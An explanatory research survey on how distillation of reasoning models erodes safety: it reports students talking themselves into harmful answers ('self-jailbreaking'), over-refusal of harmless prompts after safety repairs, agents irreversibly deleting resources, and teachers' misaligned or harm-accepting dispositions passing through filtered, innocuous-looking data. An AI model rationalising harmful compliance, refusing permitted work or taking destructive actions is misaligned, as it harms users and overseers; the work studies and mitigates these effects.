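Some students identify a request as harmful, then produce a justification for answering it, such as an assumption that the user has a legitimate purpose or that the question is hypothetical. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In ordinary jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training, but here the model produces the justification itself.

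The researchers tested open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts. The models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. The threshold for "unsafe" was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), and the researchers fixed each reasoning trace at 500 tokens, so the rates might differ in normal use.

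The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking sentences in the traces, and its labels agreed well with theirs on 250 traces. It found at least one such sentence in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave an unsafe answer. The other cases need a different explanation, such as a weaker refusal at the start of the answer.

The activations of s1.1-7B show how this can happen. In one trace, the model's score for perceived harmfulness first reflected the danger of the request, then fell as the model suggested innocent explanations, while its compliance score rose. When the researchers strengthened the activations for perceived harmfulness just after a sentence suggesting an innocent explanation, refusals returned. This intervention is better evidence than the scores alone that perceived harmfulness affects whether the model refuses.

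A change in reasoning could produce unsafe answers even if the student's way of choosing an answer from a given trace stayed the same. Write $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer to prompt $x$. The total KL divergence between the student and its starting model splits into two parts:

$$D(z, y \mid x) = D(z \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

The first part measures the change in the traces, and the second measures the change in the answers that follow a given trace. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* uses a similar decomposition to argue that reasoning training can cause broad changes in behaviour. Small differences per token add up over a long trace. For example, an average divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 50 over 500 tokens.

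The total divergence is a poor measure of safety loss, however, because it shows how much a model has changed but not whether the change is harmful. On the toxicity prompts, the paper reports a divergence of about 357 for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and 346 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Yet the distilled students' toxicity scores averaged 20.3%, compared with 31.4% for the reinforcement-learning models. (The toxicity scores cover more models than the divergences do.)

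It's also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the teacher. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data and did not find the phrases it often used to excuse harmful requests, so it probably didn't copy them directly. R1's maths traces may have taught it to keep looking for another interpretation when it got stuck, which helps with hard problems but can also lead to an excuse for complying with a harmful request. The behaviour can also arise without a teacher. UniReason, which Yong and Bach describe as trained only by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 maths problems, also reasoned its way into complying.

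## Can a teacher's dispositions pass through answers that never mention them?

They can, at least when researchers have deliberately given the teacher an unusual disposition. To test this, researchers train copies of one student on text from two versions of the same teacher, so a consistent difference between the students has to come from the teacher. The work on harmless fine-tuning lacked this comparison.

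### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) called the effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, they used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano, a small proprietary OpenAI model, that it loved owls. They then asked it to extend a short list of numbers with up to ten more, each no longer than three digits. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the permitted format.

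The researchers fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of these lists without the system prompt. When they asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, it named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on lists from a teacher with no such prompt didn't develop the preference.

They also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned a teacher to write insecure code, which earlier research had shown can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. This time the filter also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. In a variant, the teacher wrote reasoning for school maths problems, and the team kept only correct solutions that a judge model rated harmless. The students gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions up to about 10% of the time, while control students almost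 never did.

Most of these transfers failed when teacher and student started from different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, but they reportedly share their starting weights.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount $d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the raw scores that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for the training prompts, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of how much each score changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by approximately

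$$f(\theta_0 + d) - f(\theta_0) \approx J d$$

If training makes the student reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of scores, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d$$

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

$$d^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\, d^{\top}J^{\top}J d = \eta\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

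A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the direction the teacher moved. This holds whatever the prompts are about. The product is zero only if the trait leaves the teacher's scores on those prompts unchanged.

SFT matches probabilities instead of raw scores, which puts another matrix between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but that matrix can't make the product negative either. SFT also learns from sampled text, so the result holds only on average over the answers the teacher might have written, and an individual answer can push the student the other way.

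The guarantee covers only progress on the objective that produced $d$, and only for a small enough step. Other behaviours can move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Suppose a model has two weights, with $d = (1, 0)$, and its only score changes by $J = (1, 2)$. The student's step is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so its product with $d$ is positive. But if the strength of some behaviour equals the first weight minus the second, the teacher's change strengthened that behaviour and the student's step weakens it. By contrast, if the teacher took one gradient step on text about loving owls, a small enough step toward imitating its numbers also lowers the student's loss on that text, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but it applies only loosely to their owl teacher, because a system prompt doesn't change any weights.

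Now let the student start from a different base model, with weights $\phi_0$, scores $g(\phi_0)$ and Jacobian $K$. Its first step is

$$\Delta\phi = \eta\, K^{\top}\big[\,f(\theta_0) - g(\phi_0) + J d\,\big]$$

The difference $f(\theta_0) - g(\phi_0)$ covers all the ways the two base models already disagreed, which have nothing to do with the trait. The trait contributes $K^{\top}Jd$, which isn't guaranteed to point in any particular direction. The two models may not even have the same number of weights, and then multiplying the step by $d$ is meaningless. A developer who trains an open model on a proprietary teacher's answers is nearly always in this position.

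The trait could still transfer. Let $r$ be a change to the student's weights that would strengthen the trait. The trait's contribution moves the student along $r$ by $\eta\,(Kr)^{\top}(Jd)$, which is positive if strengthening the trait would change the student's scores in roughly the way it changed the teacher's. Two models pretrained on much of the same web text may well associate a cautious attitude with the same words, but they seem less likely to associate owls with the same three-digit numbers. That would fit the failures to transfer traits through number lists, and it suggests ordinary prose might transfer a trait between unrelated models more easily.

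### Correct science answers from two teachers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested this with prose. They trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the same 22 unfinished sentences, with different endings for each version. One sentence began "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

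The test was ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoidance score is the share of scenarios in which the model avoids the harm. Unaltered Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the harm-accepting version 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%. The three were about equally good at science questions and at following instructions.

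All three then answered science and other technical questions, showing their working. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three had answered correctly at least once, which left 6,943 questions, each with one correct answer per teacher. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They fine-tuned three assistants on each set of answers: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B has the same developer as the teacher but an older and smaller base model, while the other two come from different families. They then repeated the procedure with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher.

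| Teacher | Student | Before training | After harm-accepting teacher | After unaltered teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 13.6 |
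| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

The gap is the difference in harm avoidance between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers. Tang and Yen use the term "imprinting" for a lasting shift that depends on the teacher in this way. In one test scenario, faster delivery routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same costs and benefits, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had accepted the risk, while the other student chose safety.

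The two largest gaps slightly overstate the effect. When the team retrained those students with two other random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite, so the averages over three runs are 23.2 and 19.6. The effect is still far too large and consistent to be chance.

A gap can also appear when the harm-accepting teacher's students improve. Two of the three students taught by the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher avoided harm more often than before training, but much less often than students of the other versions. Some of the extra caution in the harm-avoiding teacher's students was misplaced. When only property was at risk, Qwen2.5-7B took the practical option 85% of the time after training on that teacher's answers, compared with 95% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's.

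The Mistral results are much weaker. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points and the two Qwen teachers by 31.4, so the smaller difference between the Mistral teachers explains little of the weaker result. Granite showed a large gap with the Qwen teachers but almost none with the Mistral teachers. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause. Imprinting evidently depends on the pair of models, and two teacher families aren't enough to say which result is more typical.

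On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure compliance with harmful requests, the students showed no consistent difference by teacher. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20.5% of HarmBench requests after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and 22.0% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. The teachers themselves hardly differed on these tests (5.5% and 5.0% on HarmBench for the Qwen pair), because their training had changed how they weighed risks to people against a goal but not their refusals. The students therefore had little difference to inherit, so these results don't show whether refusals can transfer this way.

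A test of tool use gave a mixed result. Granite had access to an explicitly harmful tool, while the proper tool failed repeatedly. Among scenarios where it used any tool, Granite misused the harmful one in 74.7% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in 68.1% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. But the harm-avoiding teacher's student abandoned more scenarios, and counting every unfinished scenario as a failure would nearly eliminate the difference.

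### The 2% of positions where the teachers part

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the text before each token in every answer. They marked the token as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer would pick it and the other teacher would pick a different one. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced subliminal learning from number lists to such tokens.

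Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens. Most were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the most common ones were words about harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's. The word "hold" was a divergence token in 39% of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in none in the harm-accepting teacher's.

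They then retrained the students with those positions left out of the loss. As a control, they trained others with the same number of random positions left out.

| Student | Gap, all positions | Gap without random positions | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

The Granite result is good evidence that these positions matter, because its gap of 9.5 points is well below 16.7, the smallest gap in Granite's three ordinary runs. The Qwen2.5-7B result is less convincing, since one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7 with nothing left out. A significant gap remained in both students, so either the rest of the text carries some of the signal or this definition misses some of the positions that do. For instance, it doesn't count positions where both teachers would pick the same token but with different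 confidence.

Rewriting the answers didn't remove the effect either. The team had each untrained student model paraphrase all the answers, kept the final answers unchanged, and trained new students on the results. The gap remained in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, but its size varied a lot. For the Granite student, it was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, 14.7 with Ministral and 7.3 with Granite itself.

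These paraphrases were fairly light, which makes the result less surprising. When Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, over 90% of the words from the divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new text. About two thirds were also divergence tokens in the new text, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words. A rewriter that worked only from the final answer, without seeing the teacher's wording, would be a harder test.

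The disposition can also pass without any text from the teacher. When students learned from the Qwen3 teachers by on-policy distillation, which doesn't work through a text-only interface, the average gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite.

### Agents that learn to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a disposition to take destructive actions in agents that use tools. They trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which it always deleted or terminated something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns such as "remov", "purg" and "wipe". They trained the student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the remaining plans.

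In each of the test's 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the agent could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase had nothing to do with deletion. A student whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions reached 6.9%, and one whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Apparently the training plans were so short that students learned to act at once instead of investigating. Dang and colleagues therefore built a second test in which the agent could look up information freely and its actions took effect over several turns. In this test, the two control students chose a destructive action first about 5% of the time, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the deletion teacher's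 student did so 24.9% of the time. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible-action teacher.

The rates behind the average varied widely in the single-turn test, where three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When another model checked the filtered plans for hints of deletion, it removed one of 1,200, and retraining without that plan raised the lowest rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. Because the rate changed that much after the removal of one example, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

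The evidence that a teacher's dispositions pass to an unrelated student is weak. After learning from the Llama teacher, Qwen2.5-7B chose destructive actions first 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but the rate fell to 3.6% in one of its three runs. The overall increase was also smaller than the one that random harmless tasks caused in the Llama student.

The students mostly obeyed explicit limits. When the prompt forbade destruction, they destroyed something in only 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every condition. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase passed on none of this behaviour, though that teacher had also learned the habit less strongly.

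### How much the teacher has changed, and how much it writes

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied the difference between the two teachers in steps. They weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting a "refusal direction" from the models' activations while the models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1.

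| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They summarise transfer as the student's increase divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

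At the greatest strength, this ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama-2. Qwen2.5's students grew less safe at every step from 0.10 on, while Llama-2's barely changed until their teacher had almost stopped refusing. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists small pushes. But the early Llama-2 figures rest on only one to five unsafe answers to 100 prompts.

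The study has no teacher steered in a random direction, so some of the loss could also come from steering the teacher in any direction. The study also describes removing repetitive and failed answers from the training data, but not refusals. If the normal teacher declined some harmless prompts that the steered teacher answered, the data would differ visibly, and ordinary imitation could explain part of the result.

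More data also strengthens the effect. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with number lists in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, mainly using copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as teacher and student. They compared each student with one trained on the same amount of data from a teacher without the trait.

With little data, a student often acquired a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. For example, a teacher told to prefer tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference increased most for the intended animal in only 2 of 16 cases, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 examples.

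With the total fixed at 60,000 training rows, students learned the trait better when the rows contained more distinct lists. A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose the trait raises the chance of some digit from 10% to 11%. In 1,000 independent samples, the random error in that digit's frequency is about 0.95 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. In 40,000 independent samples, the error is about 0.15 points, so the difference is easy to detect. Repeating the same 1,000 samples forty times would leave the error at about 0.95 points.

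In another test, the teacher was prompted to be evil but still wrote only numbers. Its students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of 300 open questions after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. When asked for a way to make money quickly, the control suggested selling unused items, while the evil teacher's students suggested scams. Yet these students were about as likely as before to open with a refusal when a request was plainly harmful. As in the imprinting study, judgement on open questions changed more than refusals did. A developer who tested only refusals or only a small pilot dataset could miss the problem.

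Dong and colleagues also found transfer between model families. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, Claude or another model, removed all such names from its number lists, and trained a Gemma student on the lists. After training on 20,000 to 100,000 lists, depending on the name, the student ranked the assigned identity first. Animal and plant preferences transferred between families more weakly and noisily. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary even with number lists, although it clearly helps.

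### Blocking one route

If particular tokens carry a trait, a developer might try to ban them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this on open Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B teachers, using 16 traits based on eight rare animals and eight emotions. A teacher told that it loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit of a number slightly too often. When they banned 8 in that position, the teacher wrote 3 as the third digit too often, and when they banned that too, it wrote 8 as the third digit too often. A new excess of this kind appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and output format, and in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts.

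Banning all digits had a more obvious effect. A teacher that had been told it loved snails began to write "snail" in its lists. When the name was banned, it wrote fragments such as "sna", and when the first three letters were banned too, it wrote other words and fragments that began with "sn".

The pattern depended on how the teacher had acquired the trait. Fine-tuned teachers showed no measurable excess in ordinary lists. They did leak the animal's name when digits were unavailable, but once the researchers banned the first fragment of the name, no trace remained in the outputs measured. Their explanation is that a prompt gives the model a whole concept with many associations, while their fine-tuning mainly taught it to produce one piece of a word.

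Seemingly unrelated numbers can have quite literal associations with an animal. Across 28 animals, teachers told that they loved large, fast ones wrote more numbers of 700 and above, and teachers told that they loved small, slow ones wrote more numbers below 300.

But a student does not necessarily learn the visible excess. Kim and Choi selected answers so that a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher had the same average first digit, and the difference between their students was as large as before. Banning 14 features reduced the difference to 26% of its original size, even though the character frequencies in the teachers' outputs still differed by 81% of the original amount. A trait can therefore reappear in the teacher's output but have much less effect on the student. Training only on the 12% of tokens where the two teachers' predictions diverged preserved the whole effect, and leaving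 those tokens out reduced it to 14%.

### Four explanations compared

Shared parameters explain why number lists pass on a trait best between copies of one model, and why the content of the prompts matters little. They can't be the whole explanation, because Granite and Qwen3-32B have different base models, as do Gemma and the Qwen teacher in the identity test. Those pairs would have to associate the trait with similar changes in wording for some other reason, such as overlapping pretraining data. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying the overlap.

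Token choice and this explanation mostly address different questions. Masking shows where in the text much of the signal sits, but not why a slightly different use of "how" in a physics answer should make a student more willing to risk injuring a pedestrian. Excluding divergence tokens left more of the signal in place in worked answers than in number lists, which suggests that the signal in number lists is more concentrated in those tokens.

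Style is a serious confounder. Before settling on their final method, Tang and Yen trained a teacher to agree or disagree with statements about personality, and its harm acceptance rose from 47% to 74%. A control teacher that learned the same answer format from irrelevant statements reached 65%, so the format produced most of the change. Their final teachers avoid this problem because both learned from the same sentences in the same format. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a simple word-counting classifier could always separate the deletion teacher's plans from the original model's, which were about five times as long or more. The control teachers wrote equally short plans, however, and their students remained close to normal in the multi-turn test. A general style of writing can't account for that difference, though subtler features of phrasing might. (The visible habits that identify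 a teacher, such as its lists and favourite phrases, needn't be the ones that carry its dispositions.)

The filter's selection may also carry information. The deletion teacher mentioned deletion so often that the filter removed 39% to 84% of its plans, but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. Between 22 and 52 of the original 60 prompts survived, so the student saw an unusual selection of tasks. Inspecting the remaining plans one at a time wouldn't reveal this. But transfer persisted in larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data, so heavy selection isn't necessary for transfer. Selection also can't explain the gap in the imprinting study, because all the students of one teacher family trained on the same questions.

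The evidence best fits a combination of two effects. Altering the teacher shifts many of its small choices of wording, and training on those choices moves the student in a related direction, most reliably when the two models started out the same. Dang and colleagues could not find a specific feature of their plans that carried the disposition, and suggest there may not be one.

### What ordinary teachers pass on

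All of these experiments compare teachers that researchers altered with a prompt, extra training or steering. The alterations were often extreme, and the researchers knew which trait to test for. Outsiders can't get a copy of a commercial teacher that lacks just one of its ordinary dispositions, so the size of the effect from commercial teachers is unknown.

The results for the unaltered teachers in the imprinting study are weak evidence that ordinary dispositions transfer. Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and Mistral-Small in 36.8%. All three students avoided harm more often after learning from Qwen3-32B than after learning from Mistral-Small, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 14 for each of the others. However, the teachers also differ in style, answer length and skill, and the correctness filter may have kept different questions for each teacher, so any of these could explain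 the gap.

The rewriting experiment is another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the unaltered Qwen3-32B's answers after another unaltered model had paraphrased them. It became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding when Ministral was the rewriter, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding when Granite was. Granite was itself less harm-avoiding than Qwen2.5-7B, so the student didn't simply move towards the rewriter's level. An ordinary model's text can apparently shift a student's choices by a large amount, in a direction that the model's own behaviour doesn't predict.

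A better test would use several commercial teachers and several seeds in the same-questions comparison proposed for harmless fine-tuning. If students of more cautious teachers were consistently more cautious, and the same pattern held for many other traits and across many teachers, that would be good evidence of inheritance under normal conditions.

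## Can lost refusals be restored and unwanted traits removed?

Developers can restore refusals fairly easily, but doing so often makes the student model reason less well or decline harmless requests. Traits inherited from the teacher are harder to remove, partly because developers may not know they are there.

Before training, the developer can choose a different teacher or change the data. During training, they can alter the loss so that the student's safety behaviour changes less. Afterwards, they can give the student more safety training.

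Changing the teacher is the simplest remedy for imprinting. When Tang and Yen replaced the harm-accepting teacher's answers with those of the unaltered teacher, students avoided harm more often and their accuracy didn't change significantly. But the developer has to know which teacher is causing the problem. Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss also helped, but finding them requires two versions of the teacher, which a customer of a proprietary model doesn't have. Most of the research is therefore about treating the student.

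### What restored refusals cost in reasoning

Huang and colleagues tried to restore refusals in s1.1-32B and two other reasoning students with SFT. They compared two sets of 1,000 safety examples, training for five passes on each. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed reasoning trace and an immediate refusal. SafeChain has a long reasoning trace about each request before the answer.

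The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, and accuracy on GPQA's science questions.

| Student | Harmful: before | Harmful: DirectRefusal | Harmful: SafeChain | GPQA: before | GPQA: DirectRefusal | GPQA: SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
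| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased s1.1's gains from R1's traces. Averaged over GPQA and two maths tests, s1.1's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary assistant it was made from. On AIME 2024, its correct answers fell from 12 out of 30 to 4. SafeChain lowered s1.1's average accuracy by only 7 points, but left it almost twice as harmful as the original assistant. SafeChain also lowered LIMO's GPQA accuracy by 8 points without making it any safer.

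Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the safety tax. Their result contradicts the SafeChain paper, which reported that the data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, DeepSeek's distilled model lost only one point on GPQA but also became only slightly safer. The loss was perhaps small because another model distilled from R1 had generated the SafeChain traces, so they resembled the text DeepSeek's model had already trained on.

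Part of the loss in reasoning ability may come from the training recipe. Five passes over 1,000 examples with the same short trace could easily teach a model to stop thinking early about everything, and the safety data contained no maths or science to counteract that. Bianchi and colleagues' students lost hardly any ability when safety examples were a small part of an ordinary dataset, although those students didn't write long traces. A similar mixture of refusals and reasoning traces is an obvious thing to try. The training is quick, taking 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain on eight GPUs.

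A lower harmful score doesn't always mean the model has learned to refuse. After SafeChain training, s1.1 still tried to answer the question about a Spanish swear word but no longer found the right word.

### Harm that the model has to infer

Safety training can also work on plain requests and fail on less obvious ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested two repaired versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. One used SafePath, which intervenes early in the reasoning trace, and the other used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples.

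In one condition, the prompt stated a harmful objective outright. In the others, the model had to infer the same objective from separate pieces of information. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts from XSTest, the over-refusal test, that each model refused.

| Model | Safe when harm is stated | Safe when harm must be inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
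| With SafePath | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

After either repair, the student handled every directly stated objective safely, but it still failed on 45% of the inferred ones with STAR-1 and 18% with SafePath. With both repairs, it also declined more than a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. This would be expected if the repairs mostly taught the student to react to alarming words, which are common in those prompts and less noticeable when the harm is spread out.

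These figures overstate safety because Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the maximum score for fulfilling the harmful objective. Partly harmful answers counted as safe. A small model may also have appeared safe because it failed to work out some of the objectives. This may explain why the original student was safer when the inference was hardest (47.5%) than when it only had to put two pieces together (29.0%).

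Fifteen other models, open and proprietary, showed the same gap, so it isn't specific to repaired students. They averaged 95% to 100% on stated objectives and only 40% to 60% on inferred ones. Still, a developer who tested SafePath or STAR-1 only with direct requests would have concluded the problem was solved.

### Preference training for imprinted students

Tang and Yen tried to remove the disposition that students had picked up from the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B teacher. One of their methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It keeps a frozen copy of the student as a reference and minimises

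$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how much a change relative to the reference counts. At the start, the student and the copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an update doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. SFT would only have raised the probability of the preferred answer, whereas DPO also gives the student an explicit example of what not to write.

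The study compared three treatments. Safety SFT and "generic" DPO used matched prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. "Targeted" DPO used pairs modelled on ManagerBench, the test of whether a model puts people at risk to meet a goal. The table shows the share of ManagerBench scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Teacher | No repair | Safety SFT | Generic DPO | Targeted DPO |
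|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unaltered | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unaltered | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Harm avoidance collapsed in all four students after safety SFT. In the Qwen2.5-7B student of the unaltered teacher, compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests rose from 21% to 60%, and accuracy on unseen science and technical questions fell from 54.8% to 41.6%. The loss of accuracy suggests that this training damaged the students quite generally. SFT on safety data doesn't always backfire, since DirectRefusal did restore refusals, but a dataset labeled as safety data won't necessarily make a model safer.

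Generic DPO made all four students more harm-avoiding and left their accuracy roughly unchanged. It also cut the same Qwen student's HarmBench compliance to 7%. Targeted DPO also improved harm avoidance but barely changed HarmBench compliance, so a student can get better at weighing risks to people without getting better at refusing harmful requests.

A difference between the teachers' students remained after DPO. With the generic version, it narrowed from 14.6 to 12.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 in Granite. The Qwen change could be noise, given how much the imprinting gap had varied between training runs. A developer may care more about how cautious a student is than whether it matches another. By that standard DPO worked for Granite, since the harm-accepting teacher's student ended up well above where the unaltered teacher's student had started (65.5% against 44.7%). For Qwen,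 it fell slightly short (39.3% against 45.6%).

Granite improved but also became somewhat too cautious. When only property was at risk, the student trained on the unaltered teacher's outputs took the practical option 86% of the time before generic DPO and 69% afterwards.

### Penalising movement along the safety direction

Another approach is to prevent the loss while the student learns to reason. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first measured the loss by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 traces from AM-DeepSeek, a corpus of distilled reasoning. Afterward, both models gave harmful answers to roughly twice as many of 300 harmful prompts as before.

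Gemma 3 4B, however, became less harmful after training on traces from the same corpus (12.7% to 5.0%), and Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly in both runs. The 14B model almost never wrote a reasoning trace in response to a harmful prompt, which may explain its result. In the fine-tuned 7B model, 39% of answers with a trace were harmful, compared with 4% of answers without one.

The method has four steps.

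1. Take 520 harmful prompts and run the original model on each one twice, once followed by a fixed refusal and once by a compliant answer. At every layer, average the difference between the two sets of activations and scale it to length one. This is the safety direction $\hat{S}_\ell$ for layer $\ell$.
2. Fine-tune a trial copy without any penalty, and find the layers whose activations changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.
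3. Start the real training run. Pass each reasoning example through both the current student and the frozen original, and measure how far the student has moved along the safety direction in the chosen layers.
4. Add the square of that movement to the ordinary loss, and include more layers if safety doesn't recover.

In symbols, the movement and the new loss are

$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{student}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell, \qquad L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

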